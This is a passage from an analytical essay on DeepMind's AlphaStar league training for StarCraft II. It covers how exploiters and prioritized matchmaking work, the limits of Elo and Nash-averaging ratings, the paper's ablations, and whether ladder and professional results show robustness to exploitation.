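Resets also erase the skill an exploiter has learned. A main exploiter trains for at most 4 billion steps, or about a day, before it has to start again. By the end of training, it faces main agents that have been learning for 44 days. Playing against older snapshots helps it become competitive sooner, but this still takes longer as the main agents improve.

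League exploiters have a 25 per cent chance of being reset after each snapshot, so they train for an average of four snapshots, or about two days, between resets. Roughly one run in eighteen lasts for more than ten snapshots. Most runs are long enough for the exploiter to build on an earlier discovery, and few last so long that it settles permanently into one style.

Because a main exploiter trains for only a short time, its failures are hard to interpret. Vinyals and colleagues report that main exploiters did worse as training went on, and take this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. It could also mean that a day of training was no longer long enough to find and perfect an exploit. Win rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because exploiters would lose more often in either case.

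### What human play adds and leaves out

Exploiters could not find most strategies without human data. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and learns whether it has won only after thousands of steps. DeepMind says that even with the league, a system with no prior knowledge would have almost no chance of developing successful strategies. AlphaStar used human games in three ways.

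DeepMind first trained a network for each race to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth of the ladder, then refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. These networks already played better than 84 per cent of ranked players. Every exploiter starts from one of them, so it already has a stock of complete strategies, including some, like the Banshee strategy, that it would be unlikely to put together by trial and error.

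DeepMind also penalized agents throughout training for departing from the human-imitating network. The penalty was based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If π(a) is the agent's probability of choosing action a and h(a) is the human-imitating network's, one form of it is

D = Σ_a π(a) ln[π(a) / h(a)]

where the sum runs over all actions. It is zero when the two networks choose each action equally often.

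If the human-imitating network chooses between two buildings with probabilities of 40 and 60 per cent, and an exploiter reverses them, the divergence is 0.08. If the network chooses a building only once in 1,000 times and the exploiter chooses it half the time, the divergence is 2.8, about 34 times as large. The penalty is therefore small when an exploiter shifts its preferences among common human choices, but much larger when it adopts a choice that people almost never make. Whether the extra wins outweigh the penalty depends on how heavily DeepMind weighted it.

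Human data also entered through the strategy statistic z, a summary of how one person played one game. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, along with the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. DeepMind gave main agents a z from a randomly chosen human game and rewarded them for following it. One reward depended on the edit distance between the agent's build order and the human's, meaning the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Another depended on how many entries differed between their lists of units, buildings, effects and upgrades. Each type of reward was active 25 per cent of the time.

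These rewards kept main agents practising openings they might otherwise have dropped. They also gave exploiters a more varied target. If the main agent always opened the same way, an exploiter could win by preparing for that one opening, and the main agent could counter it by switching to another. An exploiter facing a main agent that plays many openings needs a strategy that works against a good share of them.

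Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that AlphaStar trained both types of exploiter without z, unlike main agents. The human-imitating network gave exploiters many strategies to start from, but nothing then directed a particular exploiter towards a rare one. If rushing brought the quickest improvement, several exploiters in a row could learn to rush and miss a weakness to Banshees. When Huang and colleagues retrained a version of AlphaStar, its exploiters became less able to find weaknesses as training went on, so the team gave some exploiters a z to follow.

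According to *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, heavy use of human data makes an agent more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. But AlphaStar did more than copy people. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player who advised the project, called its play "unimaginably unusual" in DeepMind's announcement. An agent can combine familiar units and openings in ways that no person has tried, and many small departures from human play can add up over a game.

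The restriction to human-like play matters more for exploiters than for main agents. A main agent can win with fairly conventional play, but an exploiter has to find whatever the main agent handles badly, which may be something no person would do. Every exploiter in AlphaStar's league started from human play and was penalized for departing from it, so the main agents practiced mostly against strategies that people might use. This suited them to a ladder of human players. An adversary trained without the penalty could explore strategies that the league's exploiters were unlikely to reach.

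## When can a league rating rise without greater robustness?

A league rating summarises how a player performs against the league, so it can change when the league changes, even if the player stays the same.

### A second scissors player

Suppose a league has one rock, one paper and one scissors player, and each wins 75 per cent of games in its favourable match-up. All three win half their games overall, so their Elo ratings are equal, and we can set them to 0. We then add an exact copy of the scissors player and refit the ratings.

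Balduzzi and colleagues proved in 2018 that fitted Elo ratings are those at which each player's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If everyone plays everyone else once, rock now wins 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.75 games on average, paper wins 1.25, and each scissors player wins 1.5. By symmetry, scissors stays at 0 while rock moves to some rating x and paper to −x. Write E(d) for the Elo formula's prediction when a player is rated d points above its opponent. Rock's total then gives

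E(2x) + 2E(x) = 1.75

and the solution is x ≈ 44. The ratings now make rock a 62 per cent favourite over paper, though rock still wins only 25 per cent of those games. More copies make this worse:

| Scissors players in the league | Rock | Paper | Each scissors player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +44 | −44 | 0 |
| 10 | +140 | −140 | 0 |
| 100 | +185 | −185 | 0 |

The same thing happens if a single scissors player plays twice as many games against the others. A rating computed from PFSP training games would therefore depend on the matchmaking rule as well as the players.

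Rock's higher rating does not make it harder to exploit, since an opponent that always plays paper still beats it 75 per cent of the time. If the rock player switches to an even mixture of the three moves, it becomes as robust as this game allows, because no opponent can beat that mixture on average. Its rating in the league with two scissors players nevertheless falls from +44 to about 0.

Fixing one player's rating as a reference point does not solve the problem. If we hold scissors at 0, rock still rises to +44. In preliminary experiments for *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) compared agents for board games such as Go and Othello, and found that the Elo ratings of fixed agents varied significantly when they changed which other agents they evaluated. They therefore relied mainly on win rates against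 one pretrained opponent for each game. These win rates don't depend on a pool, but each measures play against only one opponent.

### Beating the weak, beating the pool and getting better

Weak opponents can also raise a rating, even in a game without cycles. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) gives an example with three players. The first has a slight edge over both of the others, and the second beats the third almost every time. If the first wins 55 per cent of its games against each opponent and the second wins 95 per cent against the third, the second wins 70 per cent of its games overall and the first only 55. Elo then rates the second player 77 points above the first, although the first is favoured against both opponents. An agent that switched from the first style to the second would gain rating but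 become easier to beat.

An agent's rating can also rise because it specialises against the current pool. For example, a main agent may learn only the timing of one particular rush. If 30 snapshots use that rush, the agent's rating will jump, though an earlier rush may still beat it.

The third way is to improve in general. An agent that learns to scout for rushes and respond to what it sees will also beat the 30 snapshots, and it has a good chance against rushes that come at other times. Its rating might rise by the same amount as the specialist's.

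PFSP discourages the first of these, at least when the weak opponents are few. With f_hard at p = 1, the agent minimises the sum of its squared loss rates. Cutting its loss rate against a hard opponent from 55 to 54 per cent lowers that sum by 0.0109, while cutting it against a weak opponent from 5 per cent to zero lowers the sum by only 0.0025. Under FSP, the improvement against the weak opponent would count five times as much as the improvement against the hard one.

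PFSP does not correct for duplicates, because it weights each snapshot separately. In the league with two scissors players, an agent that plays the even mixture has the same win rate against all four snapshots, so half of its PFSP games are against scissors. Always playing rock would win 56 per cent of its games, so training pushes the agent towards rock, which the Elo ratings also favour. Near-duplicates seem likely in AlphaStar's league, because its exploiters kept restarting from the same human-imitating networks and several may have found nearly the same rush.

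The specialist and the agent that scouts have the same win rates against everyone in the league, so PFSP gives them the same opponents in the same proportions. Their win rates differ only after an exploiter that rushes earlier saves a snapshot to the league.

### How training shaped AlphaStar's payoff matrix

In a real league, most new players join after training to beat the players already there. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, found signs of this in the payoff matrix of AlphaStar's 900 players.

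"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" argues more broadly that games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the upper end because few strategies play very well, and at the lower end because few lose to everything, and those that do are usually meant to lose.

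AlphaStar's matrix also had this shape. Its narrow bottom is odd because no AlphaStar agent tried to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues attribute this to the order of training. Later agents trained to beat the earliest players, but the earliest players never trained to defend against later ones, so their results look like those of agents designed to lose. Cycles appeared as exploiters joined the league. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore say that the matrix describes AlphaStar's league, which may differ from StarCraft II as a whole. They would expect a cone with a wide base if they could sample weak strategies more evenly.

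This complicates any rating that compares the last agents with the first. The gap reflects both real skill and preparation against those particular opponents. A new opponent without that preparation might find an early snapshot harder to beat than its rating suggests. The matrix alone does not show how much each contributes to the gap.

A smaller league has a similar problem. Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, trained simulated humanoid robots to play tag. One network learned both to chase and to evade, and PFSP with squared weights chose its opponents from a league of past checkpoints. The network's Elo rating, measured relative to the untrained network at 0, rose steeply for about 5,000 iterations and then stayed near 1,200.

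Play kept changing after the rating levelled off. Around iteration 19,000, the chaser began to beat earlier evaders more often, and between 39,000 and 43,000 the evader improved against earlier chasers. Hogg and colleagues warn that the ratings measure strength only relative to the league's own checkpoints. A flat curve means that later checkpoints are not uniformly stronger than earlier ones, but the agents may still be learning. These results come from a single training run.

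The figure of 1,200 also depends partly on how many games the team played. Each new checkpoint played 4,096 games, split evenly among all earlier ones, and the team added one imaginary draw per pair so that winning every game would not produce an infinite rating. The checkpoint at iteration 40,000 had 16 predecessors, so it played 256 games against the untrained network. If it won them all, that pairing alone would put it 400 × log₁₀(513) = 1,084 points ahead. If it had played and won 4,096 games against that network, the gap would be 1,565 points.

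### When beating the pool does mean progress

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that beating every member of a training pool guarantees general progress if the pool contains a complete cluster of strategies. The first cluster contains every strategy used in the Nash equilibrium of the whole game. The second contains every strategy used in the equilibrium of what remains, and so on until no strategies are left. A new strategy that beats every member of such a pool must belong to a higher cluster, meaning one formed earlier.

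It is hard to know whether a pool contains a complete cluster, because the clusters in the theorem are drawn from every strategy in the game, while a league's payoff matrix covers only the strategies that training has found. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that even ten-minute games of StarCraft contain a cycle of at least 2^36,000 strategies. In their construction, players identify themselves to each other through tiny movements, then win or lose according to a table agreed in advance.

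Nobody would play like that. The paper predicts that cycles are much smaller among strong strategies. In its simulations of smaller games, such as Connect Four, small populations kept cycling, while those above a critical size nearly always reached the best strategy available. But there is no simple way to find the critical size for a game as large as StarCraft II, so we can't say whether 900 players are enough.

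### Ratings that ignore duplicates

Researchers have developed several measures that do not reward an agent for beating many copies of the same opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in 2018. It starts from the log-odds of each pairing, A_ij = ln[p_ij/(1 − p_ij)], where p_ij is the chance that player i beats player j. It then finds a Nash equilibrium p* of the game in which each side picks a player from the pool. If there are several equilibria, it takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Player i's rating is its average log-odds against that mixture:

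n_i = Σ_j A_ij p*_j

In the league with two scissors players, the equilibrium gives rock and paper a third of the weight each and splits the last third between the two scissors players. Rock's log-odds are −1.10 against paper and +1.10 against scissors, so its rating is (−1.10 + 1.10)/3 = 0. Every other player's rating is also 0, however many copies of scissors we add.

Nash averaging also corrects the ranking in the example from Bertrand and colleagues. The first player beats each of the other two in 55 per cent of games, so it receives all the weight and the highest rating. The other two receive equal ratings, even though one beats the other 95 per cent of the time, because Nash averaging measures only how players do against the strongest mixture in the pool.

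A very small change in results can also change the equilibrium abruptly. If the first player's win rate against the second fell from 50.1 to 49.9 per cent, all the weight would move to the second player. The third player would then face an opponent it beats 5 per cent of the time instead of 45 per cent, and its rating would fall sharply. When a league estimates win rates from a limited number of games, noise alone could cause such a change.

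Relative population performance (RPP), which Balduzzi and colleagues defined in 2019, compares two populations instead of rating individual players. Let φ_ij be the advantage of player i in the first population over player j in the second, for example its win rate minus one half. Each side chooses a mixture of its own players, p for the first and q for the second, so that neither can do better by changing its mixture. The RPP is the expected result:

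RPP = Σ_i Σ_j p_i φ_ij q_j

Suppose the first population has only rock and paper players, and the second has rock, paper and scissors players. The first population's best mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper, and the second's is two thirds paper and one third scissors. The RPP is −0.083, so the first population wins 41.7 per cent of games. Adding another scissors player to the second population would not change the RPP, but adding one to the first would raise it to zero.

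Adding players to a population can never lower its RPP against a fixed opponent, because the equilibrium can assign them zero probability. A league's RPP can therefore rise as the league becomes more varied, even if no single agent in it is harder to beat. A population of rock, paper and scissors has an RPP of zero against any population that uses the same three moves, yet each of its members loses 75 per cent of its games to its counter.

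*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends duplicate-immune ratings to games with more than two players and games that are not zero-sum. The method uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared plan assigns strategies to all players, perhaps at random, and no player would gain on average by committing to a single strategy instead. A strategy's rating is the average gain from switching to it, which is at most zero in equilibrium.

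Many equilibria may exist, so deviation ratings use the one that minimizes the largest gain a player could get by switching strategies, then the next largest, and so on. In two-player zero-sum games, the resulting ratings match Nash averaging up to a constant, so they add little to it for one-against-one StarCraft II.

### Strategies outside the pool

All these measures are computed from the payoff matrix, so two agents with the same win rates against everyone in the pool get the same Elo rating, Nash average and deviation rating. One of them could still lose every game to a strategy outside the pool.

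In a league with only the rock and paper players, paper wins 75 per cent of the games, so Elo rates paper at +95 and rock at −95, and Nash averaging gives paper all the weight. Nothing in the data suggests that paper has a weakness. When a scissors player joins, all three ratings become 0, so paper loses 95 points without having changed. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point about agents like rock, which look inferior but may belong to a cycle that is only partly in the pool.

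When Marris and colleagues tested their own method, deviation ratings, it corrected for too many copies of a strategy but not for a missing one. They drew populations of mixed strategies from a variant of rock-paper-scissors that penalises both players for choosing the same move. When most of the population played close to paper, simple averaging ranked scissors highest, while deviation ratings rated all the strategies equally. But when the population contained only strategies that rarely played scissors, the cycle disappeared and paper ranked highest under deviation ratings too.

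In another experiment, they used ratings to decide which strategies to keep. They started with eight random strategies per player, repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones, and measured how much a player could gain by switching to any strategy in the whole game. Deviation ratings reduced this gain in both a zero-sum game and one that was not zero-sum, while simple averages reduced it only in the zero-sum game. A pool-based rating can help make a population more robust, but the team needed a separate measurement to show it. They could measure this because a computer could work through every line of play in these games, which is impossible in StarCraft II.

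## What did AlphaStar's own experiments show?

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind ran ablations, retraining AlphaStar with one component removed or replaced, to find out what each part of its training contributed. These experiments were small. Protoss played Protoss on a single map, and training stopped after 10 billion steps, which would take a little over two days at the speed of the full 44-day run. If main agents saved snapshots at the usual interval, each saved only about five.

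The team then estimated an Elo rating for each version of the main agent from about 11,000 games against a pool of 57 test agents. Seventeen followed strategies the team had chosen by hand, and the other 40 were the first 20 Protoss main agents and the first 20 Protoss league exploiters from the full league. On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and StarCraft II's built-in "elite" bot scores 603.

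### Strength from self-play, memory from old opponents

One set of experiments varied only the choice of opponents:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| FSP | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

The last column measures forgetting. At each point in training, the team found the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, then averaged these minimums over the run.

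Self-play is rated only 21 Elo points below the mixture, which predicts that it would win about 47 of 100 games between the two. The gap is wider on the forgetting measure, which is an agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against. Self-play averaged 46 per cent on this measure, 25 percentage points below the mixture's 71 per cent, so the self-play agent often had at least one past version that it could no longer beat in most games.

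The two measures can differ this much because a rating averages over many opponents. If the forgotten version were one of the 57 test agents, and the agent's win rate against it fell from 71 to 46 per cent, the agent's average win rate would drop by only 0.4 percentage points. That would lower its Elo rating by about 3 points if it wins half its games overall. But someone trying to beat the agent could copy that version's strategy and use it in every game.

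The 21-point gap between self-play and the mixture may be due to chance. Even with 11,000 games, a rating has a standard error of at least 3 points on the chess scale, or 8 by the formula printed in the paper. Training results also vary by chance, and the paper gives only one rating per method, with no range across repeated runs. It seems safest to treat the two methods as equally strong against this pool. The larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance.

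Adding self-play to PFSP raised the rating by 267 points but barely changed forgetting, meaning lapses against past versions. Without self-play, the newest opponent an agent can meet is its own latest snapshot, which may be up to 11 hours old, so it gets few even games. Adding PFSP to self-play almost eliminated forgetting and barely changed the rating.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to prioritization. PFSP alone beat FSP alone by 130 points, and Vinyals and colleagues report that it also produced a stronger population and a less exploitable solution. But the two methods scored almost the same on forgetting, and the ablation did not include a mixture of self-play and ordinary FSP, so any regular practice against old snapshots may have been enough to prevent self-play's forgetting.

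However, PFSP had only about five snapshots to choose from in this experiment. FSP wastes more games as easy snapshots accumulate, so two days of training may understate how much prioritization helped in a league of almost 900 players.

### What the exploiters added

A second set of experiments started from the half-and-half mixture and added exploiters:

| League | Main agent's Elo rating | RPP of the whole league |
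|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Together, the exploiters added 284 Elo points, more than 13 times the gap between self-play alone and the mixture. Under the Elo formula used in chess, the main agent trained with both kinds of exploiter would beat the one trained without them in 84 per cent of games. Under the paper's own formula, it would win 67 per cent.

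PFSP contributed to these gains, because exploiters affect a main agent only through their snapshots, which an agent trained purely by self-play would never face. The experiment also adds league exploiters only after main exploiters, so it does not show how much league exploiters would help on their own. If every learning agent got its own 10 billion steps, the larger leagues also used more computing power, and a league of only main agents might have closed part of the gap by training for longer.

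The RPP figures are less informative about the main agents, though they look even more impressive. RPP covers the whole league, so adding exploiters could have raised it even if the main agents had learned nothing from them. The paper describes RPP as a measure of exploitability, but RPP measures only exploitation by players in the opposing population.

The Elo ratings avoid the first problem because they cover only the main agents. Their weakness is that 20 of the 57 test agents were league exploiters. A main agent that had trained against league exploiters in the ablation had an advantage against these 20, which came from the full run but started from the same kind of human-imitating network and trained under the same rules.

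This could explain a good deal of the last 131 points. If all the test agents are equally strong and the main agent initially wins half its games, a gain of 131 points under the paper's formula raises its average win rate to 58 per cent. It could reach that average by winning 73 per cent of its games against the 20 league exploiters, without improving against any other agent. On the chess scale, the same gain would require an average of 68 per cent, slightly more than the agent could reach by beating those 20 opponents every time and improving against no one else.

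The 153-point gain from adding main exploiters is harder to discount, because the test pool contained no main exploiters. Practice against them made the main agent better against other kinds of opponents, which is good evidence that it learned something general. However, none of the test agents was trained to exploit the particular agent it faced.

Human data made a bigger difference than any choice of opponents. Without it, the agent scored only 149, compared with 418 for the game's "very easy" bot. The network trained to imitate humans scored 936 before any reinforcement learning, and 1,020 after reinforcement learning with no further use of human data. Penalizing departures from human play raised the score to 1,400, and also rewarding the agent for following human strategies raised it to 1,540. The penalty alone added 380 points, more than both types of exploiter together. Human data kept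 more strategies in use, and a matchmaker can only choose among strategies that agents still play.

Letting agents act twice as fast lowered their rating by 129 points. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents spent more effort on refining their control of individual units than on learning varied strategies.

### The decline of the main exploiters

The analysis of the full 44-day league used about 130 million games, or roughly 320 per pair of players if spread evenly. The main agents' ratings rose steadily in all three races. Vinyals and colleagues argued that the main agents had also become more robust, because the main exploiters got worse and the main agents did better against strategies held out of training.

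Exploiters should have less success if main agents become harder to exploit, but the figure that shows their decline does not measure this directly. It plots Elo ratings calculated against the entire league of almost 900 players, whereas a main exploiter trains to beat the three current main agents.

An early exploiter might beat the current main agents in 30 per cent of games and all other agents in 60 per cent, while a later one beats the main agents of its day in 80 per cent but all other agents in only 40 per cent. The later exploiter would have a much lower rating, even though it beats its targets far more often. Exploiters may well have had to specialise like this as the main agents' more obvious weaknesses disappeared. More direct evidence than ratings would be the exploiters' win rates against the main agents they trained against, and the share of exploiters that reached the 70 per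 cent target before time ran out.

Even a fall in those win rates could simply reflect the exploiters' limited training time. On day 2, a main agent has had about twice as much training as a main exploiter can get before it resets, and by day 44 it has had almost 48 times as much.

An adversary that almost never wins also has little to learn from. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes an adversary that learned to beat a chess program saved after 50,000 training updates but failed against versions saved after 100,000 or more. The paper attributes these failures to the adversary, which probably never found a first win to build on, rather than to the program becoming more robust.

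AlphaStar's exploiters were less likely to get stuck in this way, because they started from human strategies and could practise against older main agents. But their common starting point may have limited the variety of weaknesses they found. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later StarCraft II project, a league with more varied exploiters produced stronger main agents than an imitation of AlphaStar's league did.

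Still, some evidence supports DeepMind's interpretation. The exploiters' time limit stayed the same throughout, so if they did win less often against the main agents, a day of training achieved less on day 40 than on day 5. The main agents would then have become more robust against an adversary with a day to train, though one with a month might still succeed. The payoff matrix also shows that recent main agents consistently beat older exploiters, so they had learned to cover the weaknesses those exploiters had found, at least against the same snapshots.

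### Seventeen held-out strategies

The league's exploiters helped train the main agents, so the team also wanted opponents that had played no part in that training. It trained 17 validation agents in a separate setup without exploiters and gave each a fixed human strategy to follow, such as building flying units early or attacking early with defensive buildings placed near the opponent's base (a cannon rush).

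As training went on, the main agents beat a growing share of these strategies. (The caption of the figure has this backwards and describes the share of validation agents that beat the main agents. The axis label, "Validation strategies beaten", and the main text both have the main agents improving.)

This is probably the paper's best evidence that the main agents learned more than how to beat their own league. Memorising the timing of one league snapshot's rush would not have helped much against opponents from outside the league.

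The test was fairly lenient, however. A strategy counted as beaten if the main agent won more than 80 of 160 games, so one that still won 79 counted the same as one that never won. That difference would matter a great deal to an opponent looking for a weakness. With so few games, a main agent with a true win rate of 45 per cent would also have about a 9 per cent chance of passing by luck.

The choice of strategies also limits what the results show. The team picked the 17 strategies by hand from human play, and the main agents had spent much of their training following openings from human games, so they had probably used or met something similar to many of them. The validation agents did not train to exploit the main agents and could not adapt when their strategies stopped working. The results therefore show that the main agents could handle familiar strategies from unfamiliar opponents, but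 show much less about how they would handle strategies that people do not use.

A later benchmark shows how easily a fixed set of opponents can make an agent look robust. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, scored robustness using an agent's lowest win rate against seven reference opponents: a built-in bot and six agents that learned only from recorded human games. The final AlphaStar scored 100 per cent. (Their formula subtracts the lowest win rate from one, which would give AlphaStar zero, so the published scores must be the lowest win rates themselves.)

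AlphaStar's rating was almost 1,400 points above the strongest reference agent's. Any player that much stronger should win nearly every game against these agents, whether or not it has an exploitable weakness. Mathieu and colleagues point out that a Nash equilibrium would get the best possible score if the reference set contained every mixed strategy in the game, but this set contained only seven opponents.

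### The Nash mixture over time

Vinyals and colleagues also computed a Nash equilibrium of the league's payoff matrix at each stage of training. The equilibrium gave most of its weight to recent players. The main agent's snapshot 40, for example, was created on day 20 and stayed in the equilibrium until day 25, by which time newer agents completely dominated it.

The team concluded that the league was not cycling or forgetting much. The mixture is a reasonable test of that, because if the main agent had cycled through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, old snapshots would have remained useful and kept some of the weight. The win rates used to compute the mixture also support the conclusion, since recent main agents consistently beat older ones.

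But the mixture would also favour recent players if the league had a serious blind spot. For example, if training has gone from rock to paper and no player has yet tried scissors, the mixture puts all its weight on paper. The order of training also favours newer players because, as Czarnecki and colleagues note, the earliest players never trained to defend against them.

The mixture therefore shows that old strategies rarely became useful again, which is what PFSP is supposed to achieve. Because it includes only strategies that league players had learned, it cannot show how robust the newest main agent would be against other strategies.

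### Training a best response

A more direct test would be to freeze a main agent, train a new adversary against it, and track the adversary's win rate during training. DeepMind had the tools to do this, because it had trained agents against a fixed, even mixture of the first ten Protoss league exploiters to compare learning algorithms without a changing league.

AlphaStar's full learning algorithm reached an average win rate of 82 per cent against this mixture. Without two of its update rules, the rate was 49 per cent. In another version, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning received no information about the opponent's side of the game during training, and the win rate fell to 22 per cent.

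Every learner faced the same ten opponents, but a researcher with the weakest learner might have concluded that they were hard to exploit, while one with the full algorithm would have found them easy. The main exploiters' results are similarly ambiguous. They had a good learning algorithm but little time, so their failures could reflect the strength of the main agents or the exploiters' own limits.

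The same method could test the ablations, though the paper reports no such comparison. The team could train a new adversary against the main agent from each league, using the same algorithm and number of steps each time. If adversaries did worst against the agent that had trained with both types of exploiter, the 284-point gain in rating would also be a gain in robustness.

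## Did the Grandmaster rating mean people could not exploit AlphaStar?

DeepMind also tested AlphaStar against people, who could try strategies that no agent in the league had used. In 2019 it had the agents play on Battle.net, the online service where StarCraft II players find ranked matches.

Blizzard, which makes the game and runs Battle.net, asked players on its European server to opt in, and most did. They knew they might meet AlphaStar but not when, because it played under anonymous account names. Battle.net's usual matchmaking picked the opponents and the maps. AlphaStar played only four of the seven maps then in rotation, because Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks earlier and DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar for the new ones. Human players can also limit themselves to four maps.

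DeepMind tested three stages of training. For each race, the network that only imitates people played 30 games, the midpoint agent (27 days in the league) played 60, and the final agent (44 days) played another 30. Vinyals and colleagues give these results for the final agents:

| AlphaStar's race | MMR | Wins against Protoss | Wins against Terran | Wins against Zerg | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
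| Protoss | 6,275 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 18 of 30 |

On average, the three agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of the server's roughly 90,000 ranked players. About 60 people were rated above the Protoss agent and about 220 above the Zerg agent. AlphaStar still lost 29 of its 90 games.

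The final agents played on several accounts each, so DeepMind could not simply read their ratings off Battle.net. It looked for the rating r that best explained the results under Blizzard's own model,

P(win) ≈ Φ((r − r_i)/568)

where r_i is the opponent's MMR and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 300 points, for example, predicts a win rate of 70 per cent. As a check, the team applied the method to the last 200 games of Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, and got 6,334. Battle.net's own average for him was 6,336.

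However, thirty games is a small sample. Under this model, each of AlphaStar's ratings has a standard error of about 130 to 155 points, so even the ranking of the three races is uncertain.

### Strength against strangers

Almost everyone who played AlphaStar on the ladder was facing it for the first time and did not know what it was. They had no reason to prepare for it, and anyone who found a weakness could not request a rematch. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

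As with the internal Elo ratings, a serious weakness could leave the MMR almost unchanged. Suppose AlphaStar beats ordinary opponents of a given rating in 70 per cent of games, but one opponent in 20 happens to use a strategy that beats it in 90 per cent of games. Its overall win rate falls to 67 per cent, which lowers its MMR by about 48 points, less than half the standard error.

The ladder games provide some evidence against weaknesses that people find by accident. AlphaStar's win rates against stronger and weaker opponents closely followed Blizzard's model, as human players' win rates do. If ordinary opponents had often found a winning trick by chance, AlphaStar would have lost to lower-rated players more often than the model predicts. Ninety games provide much less evidence about strategies that are rare or take preparation.

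For a while, some players knew which accounts to look for. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, they noticed three accounts that had played the same number of games over a similar period. Replays showed those accounts doing things that would be extremely difficult for a person. This happened after 50 games of the midpoint test, and DeepMind stopped that test while the ratings were still rising. DeepMind switched accounts regularly during the final test.

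That was a sensible way to protect a measurement of average strength. But a test of exploitability needs opponents who know they are playing AlphaStar, and DeepMind kept that from them.

### The earlier version and MaNa's win

The best-known human victory over AlphaStar came in January 2019, against a prototype that never played on the ladder. It is easy to confuse with two other sets of agents:

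| | December 2018 agents | January 2019 prototype | Final agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the game | All visible units at once | Through a camera | Through a camera |
| Training | Up to 14 days | 7 days | 44 days |
| Match-ups | Protoss against Protoss | Protoss against Protoss | All three races |
| Maps | One | One | Four |
| Results | 10–0 against two professionals | Lost one game to MaNa | 61–29 on the ladder |

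In December 2018, AlphaStar won five games against TLO, who was not playing his usual race, and five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest professionals. These agents were allowed to act faster than the final ones.

MaNa and TLO had little chance to learn from their losses because DeepMind drew the agents from the Nash mixture of its league without replacement, so neither player met the same agent twice in a series. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, the machine-learning researcher Irpan reports that some of his friends wanted to see a professional play a long series against one agent, to find out whether the professional could learn to exploit it. Playing a mixture is a legitimate defence, but a 10–0 result against changing agents is weak evidence of how exploitable each one was.

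The January prototype had a rating above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, higher than MaNa's. MaNa beat it by landing units behind its defences from a flying transport, a manoeuvre known as a drop. Irpan describes AlphaStar responding by moving its army back and forth across the map, which wasted time.

This game shows that an agent with a very high internal rating could still respond badly to an ordinary human tactic. But it was only one game, against a prototype with a week of training, so it does not show that MaNa could have beaten the prototype regularly or that the final AlphaStar had the same weakness.

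### Weaknesses in the final version

DeepMind released replays of all the ladder games, and several professionals found flaws in AlphaStar's play. Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha pointed to a game it lost to an unusual all-air army. MaNa told DeepMind that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO mentioned clumsier errors, such as AlphaStar blowing up its own units with an area attack.

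In the same interview, TLO showed a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, credited reinforcement learning and "especially" the exploiters, which would probably have slipped through an imperfect wall. AlphaStar plausibly learned this by playing exploiters and then used it against people, though one replay isn't enough to confirm this.

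Some players went further and said that AlphaStar's mistakes were repeatable. In a StarCraft forum thread (franzji and others, 2019), one player wrote that the agent struggled when attacked from several directions and kept walking into the same trap. The player's main example was the longest Terran–Zerg game in the replays.

If the description is right, it is more worrying than an ordinary loss, because a frozen agent does not learn from its mistakes. But it is one spectator's reading of a replay. The released games also include games by the imitation-only and midpoint agents, so anyone making this argument would need to check which version made the mistake. DeepMind published the replays without the agents, so readers could not test their ideas by playing against them.

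At BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, in November 2019, the final version of AlphaStar beat Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, four games to one. Posters in the forum thread who reported the score noted that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his usual keyboard shortcuts, and they disagreed about which races the two sides had played. Five games under those conditions are evidence of AlphaStar's strength, but they gave Serral little time to look for a weakness.

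There is no good record of anyone repeatedly beating the final AlphaStar with a planned strategy, but there is also no record of a serious attempt to do so that was open to many people.

### What happened when OpenAI let the public try

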